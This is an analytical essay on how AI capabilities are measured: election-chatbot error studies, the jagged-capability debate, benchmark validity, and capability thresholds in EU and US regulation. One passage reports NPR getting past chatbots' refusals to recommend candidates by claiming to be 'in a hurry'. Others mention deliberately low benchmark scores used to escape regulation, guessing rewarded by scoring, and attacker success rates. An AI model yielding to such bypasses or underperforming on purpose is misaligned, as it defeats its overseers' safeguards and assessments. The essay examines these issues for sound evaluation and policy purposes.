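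The 17-point gap between FrontierCode's 49.1% and METR's 32% does not measure improvement in the models, because the two tests differ. FrontierCode uses different, deliberately hard tasks and marks the code against written criteria instead of asking a maintainer to judge it. This makes the marking more consistent, but the maintainers in METR's study rejected nearly a third of the code that their own projects had accepted, so no fixed list of criteria can match every maintainer's judgement. A programmer who gives an agent easier tasks and sends back poor work for correction should get usable code more often than the score suggests.

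### A dispute over voting information

Two findings about the same chatbot in the same month can conflict. Just before the US midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the evidence and the companies' replies.

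The consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the chatbots' answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

Error rates varied widely around the average. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four (Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features) had an average error rate of about 7%. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

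Anthropic replied that the testers had done part of their research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. Anthropic was questioning whether someone using the Claude app would have seen the errors, not denying that they occurred.

The testers answered that they had compared Claude's API and web responses and found them comparable. That is the right kind of evidence, and it considerably weakens Anthropic's objection, but how far it settles the matter depends on what "comparable" meant and when they made the comparison. The word could mean that the error rates were the same or only that the answers looked alike, and the date matters because the companies were changing their chatbots that month.

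The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported in mid-October that Claude would draw on a database from Democracy Works, a nonpartisan nonprofit. EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) expected the new answers on polling places and identification later that month. ChatGPT had the same data source by 20 October, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). Answers from 5 October and 25 October could therefore have come from quite different products with the same name.

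Claude's error rate of one in three is thus good evidence of how the model answered under the testers' conditions, but weaker evidence of what app users saw in the last days of the campaign. However, Anthropic gave no error rate for the app in its reply.

API results also matter in their own right. In January 2024, researchers ran a similar test of five models with about 50 election officials and other experts, and judged around half the responses inaccurate. In the Las Vegas Sun's *AI doesn't have all the answers*, they acknowledged that developer interfaces don't always give the same answers as the web chatbots, but pointed out that other AI services rely on those interfaces. A voter who asks a question on a website built with Claude may not get the safeguards in Anthropic's own app.

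### Persistent questions and typical ones

NPR also ran its own test, which led to a different dispute about test conditions. It asked five chatbots for advice on New York races while posing as three kinds of voter. At first, all five declined to recommend candidates. NPR got around most of the refusals by adding that the user was "in a hurry", and within two or three prompts four of the five gave the liberal and conservative voters lists of candidates.

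OpenAI objected that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic said that requests for advice on whom or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of US Claude conversations in one week of September. Both replies are about how often the behaviour occurs, whereas NPR tested whether it could occur at all. If a company has a rule against recommending candidates, a few successful attempts show that the rule doesn't always work. Telling a chatbot that you are in a hurry is also an ordinary thing to do.

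The September figure is also a doubtful guide to the election itself, because the people who use a system, and what they want from it, can change within weeks. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 0.51% of US conversations in that sample concerned elections or voting. By Election Day the share had passed 5%, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people still wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in low-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures.

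Different users may also get different answers to the same question. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu describes research on this at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias or accuracy.

### Three tests of election answers

Error rates in other 2026 tests ranged from 6% to 90%, largely because the tests counted different things as errors. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the research organisation Institute for Strategic Dialogue, separates incomplete answers from false ones. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI, which also marked answers for bias and choice of sources.

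| Test | Broad count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| Dewey Square Group, October | 13.9% wrong or outdated | 5.9% could mislead a voter |
| ISD, September | 29% incomplete, inaccurate or outdated | 12% could mislead a voter; 6% inaccurate |
| Forum AI, May | 90% failed on accuracy, bias or sources | nearly 36% had at least one factual error |

The figures for misleading answers, 5.9% and 12%, seem most comparable, but even these come from different months and different questions. ISD chose states partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute, which probably made its questions harder. Forum AI's election questions covered more than how to vote. These three studies therefore can't show whether chatbots improved between May and October.

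### What comparable findings must state

Before anyone treats two findings as contradictory, or as evidence of progress, both reports should state:

- the exact model and version, and the dates of the test
- the reasoning setting, and how many attempts the model had
- the tools and information available to it, such as web search or an official database
- the full prompt, and any default instructions or follow-up messages
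- whether the testers used an app or an API, and with what kind of account
- who used the system (a researcher, a program or a member of the public) and what they already knew
- how many questions there were and how the testers chose them
- who marked the answers, what counted as an error, and the total from which they calculated the rate

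## Whether capabilities are poorly characterised

A reader of two reports that state all of this can still wonder how systems that help to prove famous theorems can miscount a few coffee mugs. Many people conclude that nobody really knows what these systems can do because researchers have characterised their capabilities poorly. Whether that follows depends partly on why the systems fail at easy tasks, which observers disagree about.

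### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long had to judge what a mind knows from what it does. In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what someone does when they use it. A native English speaker who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" has made an error of performance, because they still know the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks competence in that language.

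The psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers should also apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines. Babies, for example, seem to know that unsupported objects fall, but their poor control of their hands hides it. They drop their favourite toys, yet when researchers showed them puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, they stared longer at the floating ones.

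Removing an obstacle can also confirm that the knowledge is missing. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers never learn to talk, but that might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers had a human family raise a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and taught him sign language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

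To make comparisons between people and machines fairer, Firestone recommends giving the machine human limits, giving people the machine's limits, or adapting the task to suit each. He was writing mainly about image recognition, and Millière and Rathkopf (2026) apply the distinction to language models. Calderon and colleagues found a good example in the models they tested, which had stored some facts from Wikipedia that they could recall only when given time to reason.

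The distinction can become an excuse, because a model's defenders can blame any failure on some unnamed obstacle. The studies of infants and of Nim avoided this by identifying an obstacle, removing it and observing the result. Someone could do the same with the mug question by enlarging the photograph or cropping out the back row. If the model then counted correctly, its earlier mistake probably came from difficulty seeing the mugs. That finding would interest a researcher but be of little use to someone who needed the right count from the original photograph.

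### High scores and shallow competence

Firestone's main concern was that a machine might be more capable than its failures suggest. Melanie Mitchell, the Santa Fe Institute scientist who wrote The Yale Review's essay on jagged intelligence, worries more that its successes might hide gaps in its abilities. She describes a program that classified photographs of skin lesions very accurately, partly by treating a ruler as a sign of cancer. Doctors had often placed a ruler beside the malignant lesions in the training photographs.

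If high scores depend on clues like this or on memorised answers, they should fall sharply when neither is available, and some do. Mitchell notes that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. Models also lost accuracy on older database benchmarks when researchers reworded the questions, and GPT-5 failed to catch about half of the mathematics solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning.

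Other evidence doesn't fit well with calling AI capabilities shallow. Irrelevant details like the five small kiwis, one of Mitchell's main examples, hardly affected most of the newer models in Golsefid's test. Mitchell's essay also appeared in June 2026, five months before the Riemann proof. No shortcut like the ruler could have produced a new proof that several checking programs accept. "Shallow" fairly describes what some scores measure, but not what the systems can do in general.

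Mitchell also argues that benchmark scores rarely predict what a system can do in the real world. She recalls that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and advised people to stop training them. Ten years later there was a shortage of radiologists. This shows that a forecast about a job can go badly wrong, but a job involves much more than the task a benchmark tests. METR's study of programming stayed closer to the benchmark's own task. Project maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests, but their acceptance rate still rose with benchmark scores, so a test can overstate how good models are and still track their improvement.

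### Real ability with an unfamiliar shape

Morris and colleagues accept that the abilities are real and say the problem is how they are distributed. They cite Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consulting experiment, and Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, among others, for the spread of the term "jagged". In their view, people find the failures strange because they expect a model's strengths and weaknesses to follow the human pattern. People's abilities are uneven too, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth.

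If this is right, how hard people find a task should be a poor guide to whether a model will fail at it. Dreyfuss and Raux found this for ChatGPT on 414 school mathematics problems. Morris and colleagues also expect the unevenness to last while the "floor", the level a model reaches across all tasks, keeps rising. The leading models fit that expectation so far. They answer nearly all of the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam but still make mistakes on some pictures.

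This account describes a pattern without explaining it. Almost any surprising failure would fit, and calling capabilities "jagged" doesn't help researchers predict where the next one will occur. To do that, they need to know the causes, such as how a model receives text and images or which skills its training rewarded.

More practically, Morris and colleagues suggest comparing the unevenness that benchmarks show with the unevenness that users notice. A large difference could mean that users don't know how to get good results from the model. It could also mean that the benchmark is flawed because its tasks are unlike the ones people bring to the model.

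### Ability without dependability, and the effect of scoring

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat capability and reliability as separate quantities that can improve at different speeds. They would expect a model to fail at tasks it has already completed, even as its best results get better. Their study with Rabanser and colleagues found this in AI agents, and Humanity's First Exam also suggests this.

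Inconsistency can't explain a mistake that a model makes every time, such as always misreading the same photograph. The errors in that exam were heavily concentrated in a few families, so some of them are better described as gaps in what the model can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in a passage that The Yale Review quotes, that the easier a task is to measure with a benchmark, the less it resembles complex professional work. Programming supports this, since automated tests are much easier to run than a maintainer's review but miss much of what maintainers care about. Mathematics is an exception, because proving theorems is a large part of what professional mathematicians do and a program can check a formal proof completely.

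Kalai and colleagues blame much of the problem on scoring that rewards guessing. If they are right, a model could give far fewer confident falsehoods without knowing anything more. Results on AA-Omniscience fit this well, since some of the models that knew more also gave far more wrong answers. The theory explains the errors in counting mugs less well, because a model may misread the picture and have no reason to doubt its count.

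Each of these explanations could account for some failures, and simple experiments would help to distinguish them. Suppose a model miscounts the mugs. If it usually gets the count right when someone repeats the question, the problem is reliability. If it can count the mugs in that well-known picture but not in similar new ones, Mitchell's explanation is more plausible. If it declines to answer when wrong answers are penalised, scoring is at least part of the cause. If it fails every version of a task that people find easy, it probably has the kind of gap Morris and colleagues describe.

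### Are the failures disappearing?

Some people expect the unevenness in AI systems' abilities to be temporary. Morris and colleagues, who hold a different view, mention the possibility that it belongs to one stage of development and that a sufficiently advanced system learns to remove its own weaknesses. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, was less optimistic in late 2025. The Yale Review quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and that this is very fundamental.

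The best net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 13 to 54 in under a year, and distractions that badly affected models in 2024 now do much less harm. But GPT-6.2 Astra still failed some of the simple questions that models from earlier in 2026 had failed, and agents' reliability improved only a little while their accuracy rose steadily.

Selection bias affects much of the evidence on both sides. People collect questions because a model got them wrong. Some of those errors were due to chance, and developers can train on the rest, so scores on an old list of failures will tend to rise even if models fail just as often elsewhere. A new list overstates how often models fail, because its compilers search until they find failures. A better test would have people mark answers to a random sample of ordinary requests, with a fresh sample every year.

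### What a surprising failure shows

People are surprised when a model solves a hard problem and then fails an easier one, because they expected it to solve both. The failure shows that this expectation was wrong, but the measurement behind it may have been accurate. GPT-4 scored 297 on the bar exam, and the mistake was to infer from that score that it wouldn't invent legal cases.

People sometimes misjudge models without relying on any measurement. Participants who did so in experiments by Vafa and colleagues had no benchmark scores and relied only on a single answer and their own experience of what people can do.

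Surprising failures show that an ability was poorly measured only if the failed tasks belong to the ability the test is supposed to measure, the conditions are similar to those of the test, and the failures are more common than the score implies. Suppose a model scores 98% on a test of counting objects in photographs. That score implies about 20,000 miscounts in every million requests, so one miscount is no evidence against it. But if someone picks 100 new photographs of the same kind at random and the model miscounts in six or more, we should start to doubt the score, because that would happen only about 1.5% of the time if the true rate were 98%. A collection of mistakes from social media can't be used for this check because it isn't a random selection.

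### Three complaints about measurement

People who say that capabilities are poorly characterised may mean that researchers measure the wrong thing, measure the right thing badly, or combine several things into one number. Each problem needs a different remedy.

Medical exams show how a test can measure the wrong thing. In the Oxford study of medical advice, a model's exam score was a poor guide to how well people did with its help. More and better questions would not have fixed this, because the exam left out the conversation with the patient.

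SWE-bench Verified was more relevant for anyone who wanted to know whether a model could fix a reported bug in a program. But some of its tests rejected correct fixes, and some solutions had leaked into the training data. Better tests and new tasks could solve these measurement problems.

A score can also be relevant and accurate but leave out too much detail. GPT-6.2 Astra's average on Humanity's First Exam was correct, but it didn't show that the model often got a few questions wrong. Identifying them requires results for each question.

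Good evidence supports each complaint about particular benchmarks. It would be a much bigger claim to say that benchmark scores in general poorly predict how models will do on new tasks.

### Scores on different tests move together

AI models rank fairly similarly across benchmarks, which would be unlikely if scores were mostly noise. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A correlation of 1 would mean that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated. By a rough calculation that assumes bell-shaped scores, a model that beats another on one benchmark will also beat it on a second about 77% of the time.

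The same data raise doubts about whether the benchmarks measure distinct abilities. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either correlates with scores on a test of something else. Psychologists call these convergent and discriminant validity. Epoch AI's median correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different ones. By the same rough calculation, these correspond to 80% and 75% agreement. So a model's mathematics score predicts its score on another mathematics test only slightly better than it predicts its score on a test of something else.

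Epoch AI warns that these correlations are higher when a benchmark covers models released years apart, because newer models are better at almost everything. Similarly, height and vocabulary are closely related in a group that includes both toddlers and adults, but not among adults alone. A correlation of 0.73 therefore probably overstates how well scores on one benchmark predict differences between today's leading models on another.

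Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) uses principal component analysis to look for the patterns behind these correlations. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that capture as much as possible of the variation between models. The largest component captured about half the variation and gave the benchmarks fairly similar positive weights, so it looks like general ability. A much smaller component, only borderline significant, combined strength on agent tasks with weakness on vision and very hard mathematics. Claude models were at one end and OpenAI models at the other, which explains the title. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from similar cases, which may have made the data look more regular than they are.

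A single large component has two possible explanations, which the article calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so improving it raises every score. In a contingent world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The two worlds produce similar benchmark tables but differ greatly on tasks nobody has worked on, such as counting steaming mugs. A high general score should carry over to those tasks in a deep world but might not in a contingent one.

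Epoch AI takes the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent view, because Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. But outsiders can't see the training data, so they don't know which benchmarks are unusual for a model.

### Why a common factor doesn't rule out odd failures

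A single factor can explain a lot even when models' abilities are very uneven, as the table illustrates with invented figures. The ADeLe Team, which develops a different evaluation method, calls it inconsistent to believe both that language models have only one to three underlying abilities and that they are jagged.

| | Contest mathematics | Programming | Counting mugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% | 40% |
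| Model B | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Model C | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Most adults | 5% | 2% | 98% |

Each model is ten points ahead of the one above it on every task, so a single component captures all the differences between them. Yet all three models are far better at contest mathematics than at counting mugs, the reverse of the human pattern. The analysis does not show this because it compares the models only with one another.

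The ADeLe Team also points out that an ability can't appear as a factor if every model of a generation has it or every model lacks it, because it doesn't vary between them. The number of factors also depends on which models and tests researchers include, and earlier studies have found one, two or three. So the team is right that these factors are not a full list of what models can do. But if we read a common factor as a description of how models differ from each other, it is compatible with any amount of jaggedness.

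Existing scores predict fairly well which of two models will do better on a new test, but are much less useful for predicting which tasks a particular model will fail.

### Is the common factor just size?

The common factor may reflect a model's size rather than an ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, analysed the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. In a standard factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. The number of parameters accounted for 47% of the differences between models on that factor, so Kearns regards it as a stand-in for size.

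Kearns proposes a model in which size influences several abilities, which then influence the scores:

*b* = *L*(*w* log *n* + *u*) + *e*

Here *b* is a model's scores on the 19 tasks and *n* is its number of parameters. *w* is how fast each ability grows with size, and *u* is how far this model departs from that trend. *L* is how much each task depends on each ability, and *e* is error specific to each task, such as error caused by confusing instructions. Kearns first rescales the scores because accuracy tends to follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again near the top.

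In this version, three substantial factors replace the single dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. Kearns attributes the change to including size, but the thesis's own comparisons suggest that the S-shaped curve caused it. A version with the curve but without size produced almost the same split, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The single dominant factor may have come largely from treating percentages as a straight-line measure of ability. All three new factors still rise with size, so the model hasn't fully separated them from size.

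In the thesis, Kearns also tested whether models' scores on some tasks predict their scores on another. Kearns hid one task at a time and estimated each model's abilities from the other 18. The next step was to estimate how scores on the hidden task depended on those abilities, using only the lowest-scoring 80% of models on that task, and then to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new method, 1.47 for a method based on principal components and 3.56 for model size alone.

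Both methods predicted scores better than model size did on all 19 tasks, which is good evidence that existing scores contain information about tasks outside the test. The evidence that Kearns's method is better than the other is weak, because the difference is not statistically significant and about 70% of it comes from a single task about sequences of events. The hidden tasks were also fairly similar to the known ones, since all 19 were multiple-choice tasks from the same collection.

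### Describing the questions as well as the models

Predicting which questions a model will fail requires information about the questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate each question on 18 scales in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026). Eleven scales cover mental abilities such as attention and logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to a top band of 5 or more.

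In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out. A question about where Sally will look for the marble might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. An exercise of ten simple sums that gives credit only when all ten are right rates higher than a single sum for the amount of work but the same for quantitative reasoning. Benchmark designers often make tests harder by adding many easy steps, and a low score on such a test can look like a lack of mathematical ability.

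A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales, and 15 models answered the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success. Zhou and colleagues estimated success at each level using only questions whose other demands were no higher than that level, so that those demands would not distort the measure.

Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because it is too weak on the second scale, and its strength on the third doesn't make up for that.

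Many benchmarks measure something other than their stated subject. A civil service exam meant to test logic also made heavy demands on several other abilities, and three tests of reasoning about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty. The ADeLe Team, which includes Zhou, later compared the abilities that 14 benchmarks claim to measure with those they actually measure. The highest overlap was 40%, and nine benchmarks scored zero, including those based on the American law school and college entrance exams. The criterion may be rather strict, since even these established exams scored zero.

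Rating a test's demands can also explain results that look contradictory. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second demands more.

To test prediction, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to estimate a model's chance of success on each question from the ratings and a measure of how hard the question is to guess. They then paired questions the model had got right with questions it had got wrong, and measured how often the program gave the higher chance to the one the model had got right. A coin flip would score 50%, and so would the model's average accuracy, because it gives every question the same chance.

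| What the program had not seen before | Correct order | Typical error in the predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 84% | 1 point |
| The whole task | 81% | 2 points |
| The whole benchmark | 75% | 4 points |

A far larger predictor, a language model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on the text of the questions. It did equally well on familiar tasks but slightly worse on new ones, and its results dropped sharply on new benchmarks. For new tasks, the paper reports 85% for GPT-4o, while Microsoft's account gives "~88% accuracy" for models such as GPT-4o. The 88% seems to be the paper's result for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, and it measures how often pairs are ordered correctly, not accuracy.

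Of the three complaints about measurement, this study most supports the complaint that a single number hides several. The average score across a set of answers is useless for predicting individual failures, but once someone describes the questions, the same answers yield a set of ratings that predicts those failures reasonably well. The study is also evidence against the idea that models' failures are unrelated to human ideas of difficulty, because its scales come largely from psychology and models usually did worse as the demands rose.

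On a new benchmark, the predictions order a quarter of the pairs wrongly, which is too many for someone deciding whether to trust an answer about a medicine. The predictions also lost the most accuracy on new benchmarks for models trained to reason at length, the kind most like current systems. The strongest model in the study was o1, from 2024, and Zhou and colleagues had too few very hard questions to find even its limits. The scales also do not yet cover pictures, so they could not have predicted that a model would miscount the mugs.

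## Rules that depend on what a model can do

Lawmakers and AI companies can't wait for better predictions of when a model will fail, so they already use evidence about capability to decide which models need extra safeguards. The European Union's AI Act, for example, regulates most AI systems by the risks they pose, but it regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, by their capabilities (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

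### The EU's computing threshold

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". Under the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model enters this class if it has "high impact capabilities", judged with technical tools that include benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models, so the standard rises as the best models improve.

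In practice, the law classifies models largely by the computing power used to train them. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as a multiplication. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, when there is no model to test, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of capable models. The Commission can therefore change the threshold and add benchmarks, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still uses 10²⁵.

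Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria the Commission uses when it designates models itself. They include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the computing power used, and the types of input and output. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also mentions the number of users and access to tools. These last two criteria indicate a model's impact much more than its ability, since a mediocre model with hundreds of millions of users could do more harm than an excellent one that nobody uses.

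A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and offer benchmark results as evidence. Developers normally want high scores, and most worries about benchmarks are about things that push scores up, such as leaked questions. But a developer that wants to avoid regulation would prefer a low score, which it could easily produce by using a careless prompt or giving the model too little time to reason.

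### Benchmarks as a legal trigger

In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and colleagues (2025) proposed a way for the Commission to identify high-impact capabilities from benchmarks. Scores on tests of general ability, including science questions, mathematics and programming, would be combined into one number, weighted by principal component analysis, the method Epoch AI used to look for a common factor. The enforcement authority would choose a reference model to set the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues also recommended updating the method every six months and guarding against deliberate underperformance.

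Averaging benchmark scores works well for identifying the most advanced models, because scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. It is much worse at detecting a single dangerous skill. Suppose the threshold is the average score of a reference model that scores 80% on each of four equally weighted tests. A model that scores 98% on programming and 70% on the other three averages 77%, so it falls below the threshold despite being much better at programming.

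Another study for the Commission, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining a capability trigger with safety benchmarks for particular risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That could bring a model that specialises in programming under the rules, but according to the study, these benchmarks are still in development.

### The code of practice and its enforcement

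Developers of models that pose systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks, and the EU's code of practice describes how. According to the European Commission, companies that sign the code submit a safety framework and a model report, while those that don't explain how else they intend to comply.

The code also requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as noted in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. Roughly, a result must reflect the model and not a flaw in the test, it must hold outside the test, and other people must be able to repeat it. SWE-bench Verified would have had difficulty meeting the first requirement, because some of its tests rejected correct code. Medical licensing questions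 would have difficulty meeting the second if they were used to test how well a chatbot helps patients.

A developer that follows the code is not legally presumed to have complied. European Parliament Research reports that only official technical standards create that presumption, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*),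 so it will probably have to rely heavily on tests run by the developers.

### Company frameworks and US state laws

Companies set their own thresholds. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated a frontier safety framework, which describes how a company plans to manage risks as its models become more capable. Morris and colleagues note that the leading companies' frameworks concentrate on spikes in a few critical abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

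The commitments often take an "if-then" form, in which a company promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models without proof that the models had reached such a level, because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with weapons. When a test is inconclusive, a rule that requires safeguards only if a model is shown to be dangerous can lead to the opposite decision from a rule that requires them unless the model is shown to be safe, so a framework needs to state which rule applies.

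US states have started to make these voluntary documents mandatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 impose similar duties from the start of 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California's law lets each company set its own thresholds, so two companies could lawfully draw different conclusions from the same test result.

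### Rare success and consistent success

A threshold also needs a statistic, and the right one depends on what harm the rule should prevent.

Suppose a model produces a working attack on a computer system in only 5% of its attempts. It would look hopeless on an ordinary benchmark, but an attacker can keep trying. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%

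A rule against misuse needs a measure like pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, with *k* set to the number of attempts an attacker could make.

The same calculation shows the risk to people who depend on a system. A program that decides 95% of benefit claims correctly has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one of 100 claims wrong. To have a 90% chance of deciding all 100 correctly, it would need to be right about 99.9% of the time. Such systems need a measure like pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, and some record of how serious the failures are.

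An average score can mislead both kinds of regulator at once. The invented results below are for two models on a test of ten tasks, nine of them office work and one a cyberattack.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on each office task | 90% | 80% |
| Success on the cyberattack | 0% | 5% |
| Average score | 81% | 72.5% |
| Ten office tasks in a row without a mistake | 35% | 11% |
| At least one successful attack in 100 attempts | 0% | 99.4% |

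If a regulator required extra security for any model that averages above 75%, the rule would cover A, which can't carry out the attack, and exempt B, which can. If another regulator used the same threshold to approve models for unsupervised office work, it would approve A, which has a 65% chance of making at least one mistake in ten tasks.

### When 5% is less dangerous than it looks

The 99.4% figure depends on assumptions that hold better for some crimes than for others. One is that the attempts are independent. If 5% means that the model always succeeds against one system in 20 and never against the rest, 100 attempts on the same system are no better than one. The clustered errors in Humanity's First Exam suggest that real models often fall between these extremes.

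The attacker also has to recognise a success. That is fairly easy with software, because the attack either gains access or doesn't. It is much harder with a biological weapon, because a novice may not know which of 100 sets of instructions is right, and testing each one takes time, materials and laboratory skill.

Recognition matters even more when a plan has several steps. Suppose there are five steps and the model gets each one right 5% of the time. Someone who can check each step before moving on will need about 100 attempts in total, or 20 per step. If they can check only the final result, each complete attempt has a one in 3.2 million chance of success, even though the model and its benchmark score are the same.

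A model that fails every test may still succeed for an attacker who tries enough times. If a model fails in all 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker's chance of success is below 5%, testers would need about 58 times as many attempts as the attacker, all of them failures. If the attacker can make 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 58,000. Few evaluators could run that many, so evaluators also need to look at how close the failed attempts came and which steps the model can already do.

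### Official guidance on testing

Government guidance has begun to distinguish between these statistics. The International Network advises evaluators to choose a measure that fits their purpose, such as average accuracy for typical performance or worst-case statistics for risk. It adds that the way evaluators combine repeated attempts, whether by pass@k, majority vote or average, changes what they are measuring.

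The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a draft guide to benchmark testing in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as covering how to choose tests, run them and report the results. Companies don't have to follow it. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), from the group that studied agents' reliability, quotes the draft's statement that high-stakes risk assessments "may focus on best- or worst-case behavior". Both can matter for the same model, since its best performance at hacking may do the public the most harm.

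The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to make reliability a separate aim of testing and to require, at a minimum, several runs of each task. They point to aviation, where an aircraft system must meet a reliability target that depends on the consequences of its failure. A similar rule for AI could allow a higher failure rate for drafting emails than for issuing refunds. This fits the arithmetic better than a single pass mark, although someone would still have to decide how serious each type of failure is.

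They also warn that faulty answer keys can distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. If an agent is confident in a correct answer that the key marks wrong, it looks overconfident. When the researchers removed tasks with known marking errors from the airline benchmark, nearly all the agents scored better at predicting their own success. A regulator that required well-calibrated models would therefore need a test with fewer marking errors than a regulator that looked only at accuracy.

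Much of the international guidance concerns elicitation, which means finding prompts and settings that bring out what a model can do. The International Network says evaluators should do this on different questions from those they use for the final score, because otherwise they may tune the prompt to the quirks of the test. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the questions for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final score. This split makes rare successes harder to detect because it leaves far fewer questions for the final measurement.

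NIST has also worked on other weaknesses of benchmarks. In AI 800-3, it used results from 22 leading models to show how better statistical methods can often give more precise estimates of uncertainty. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a newer draft that would help organisations design tests around their own needs. NIST also runs a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, starting with models that handle images, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

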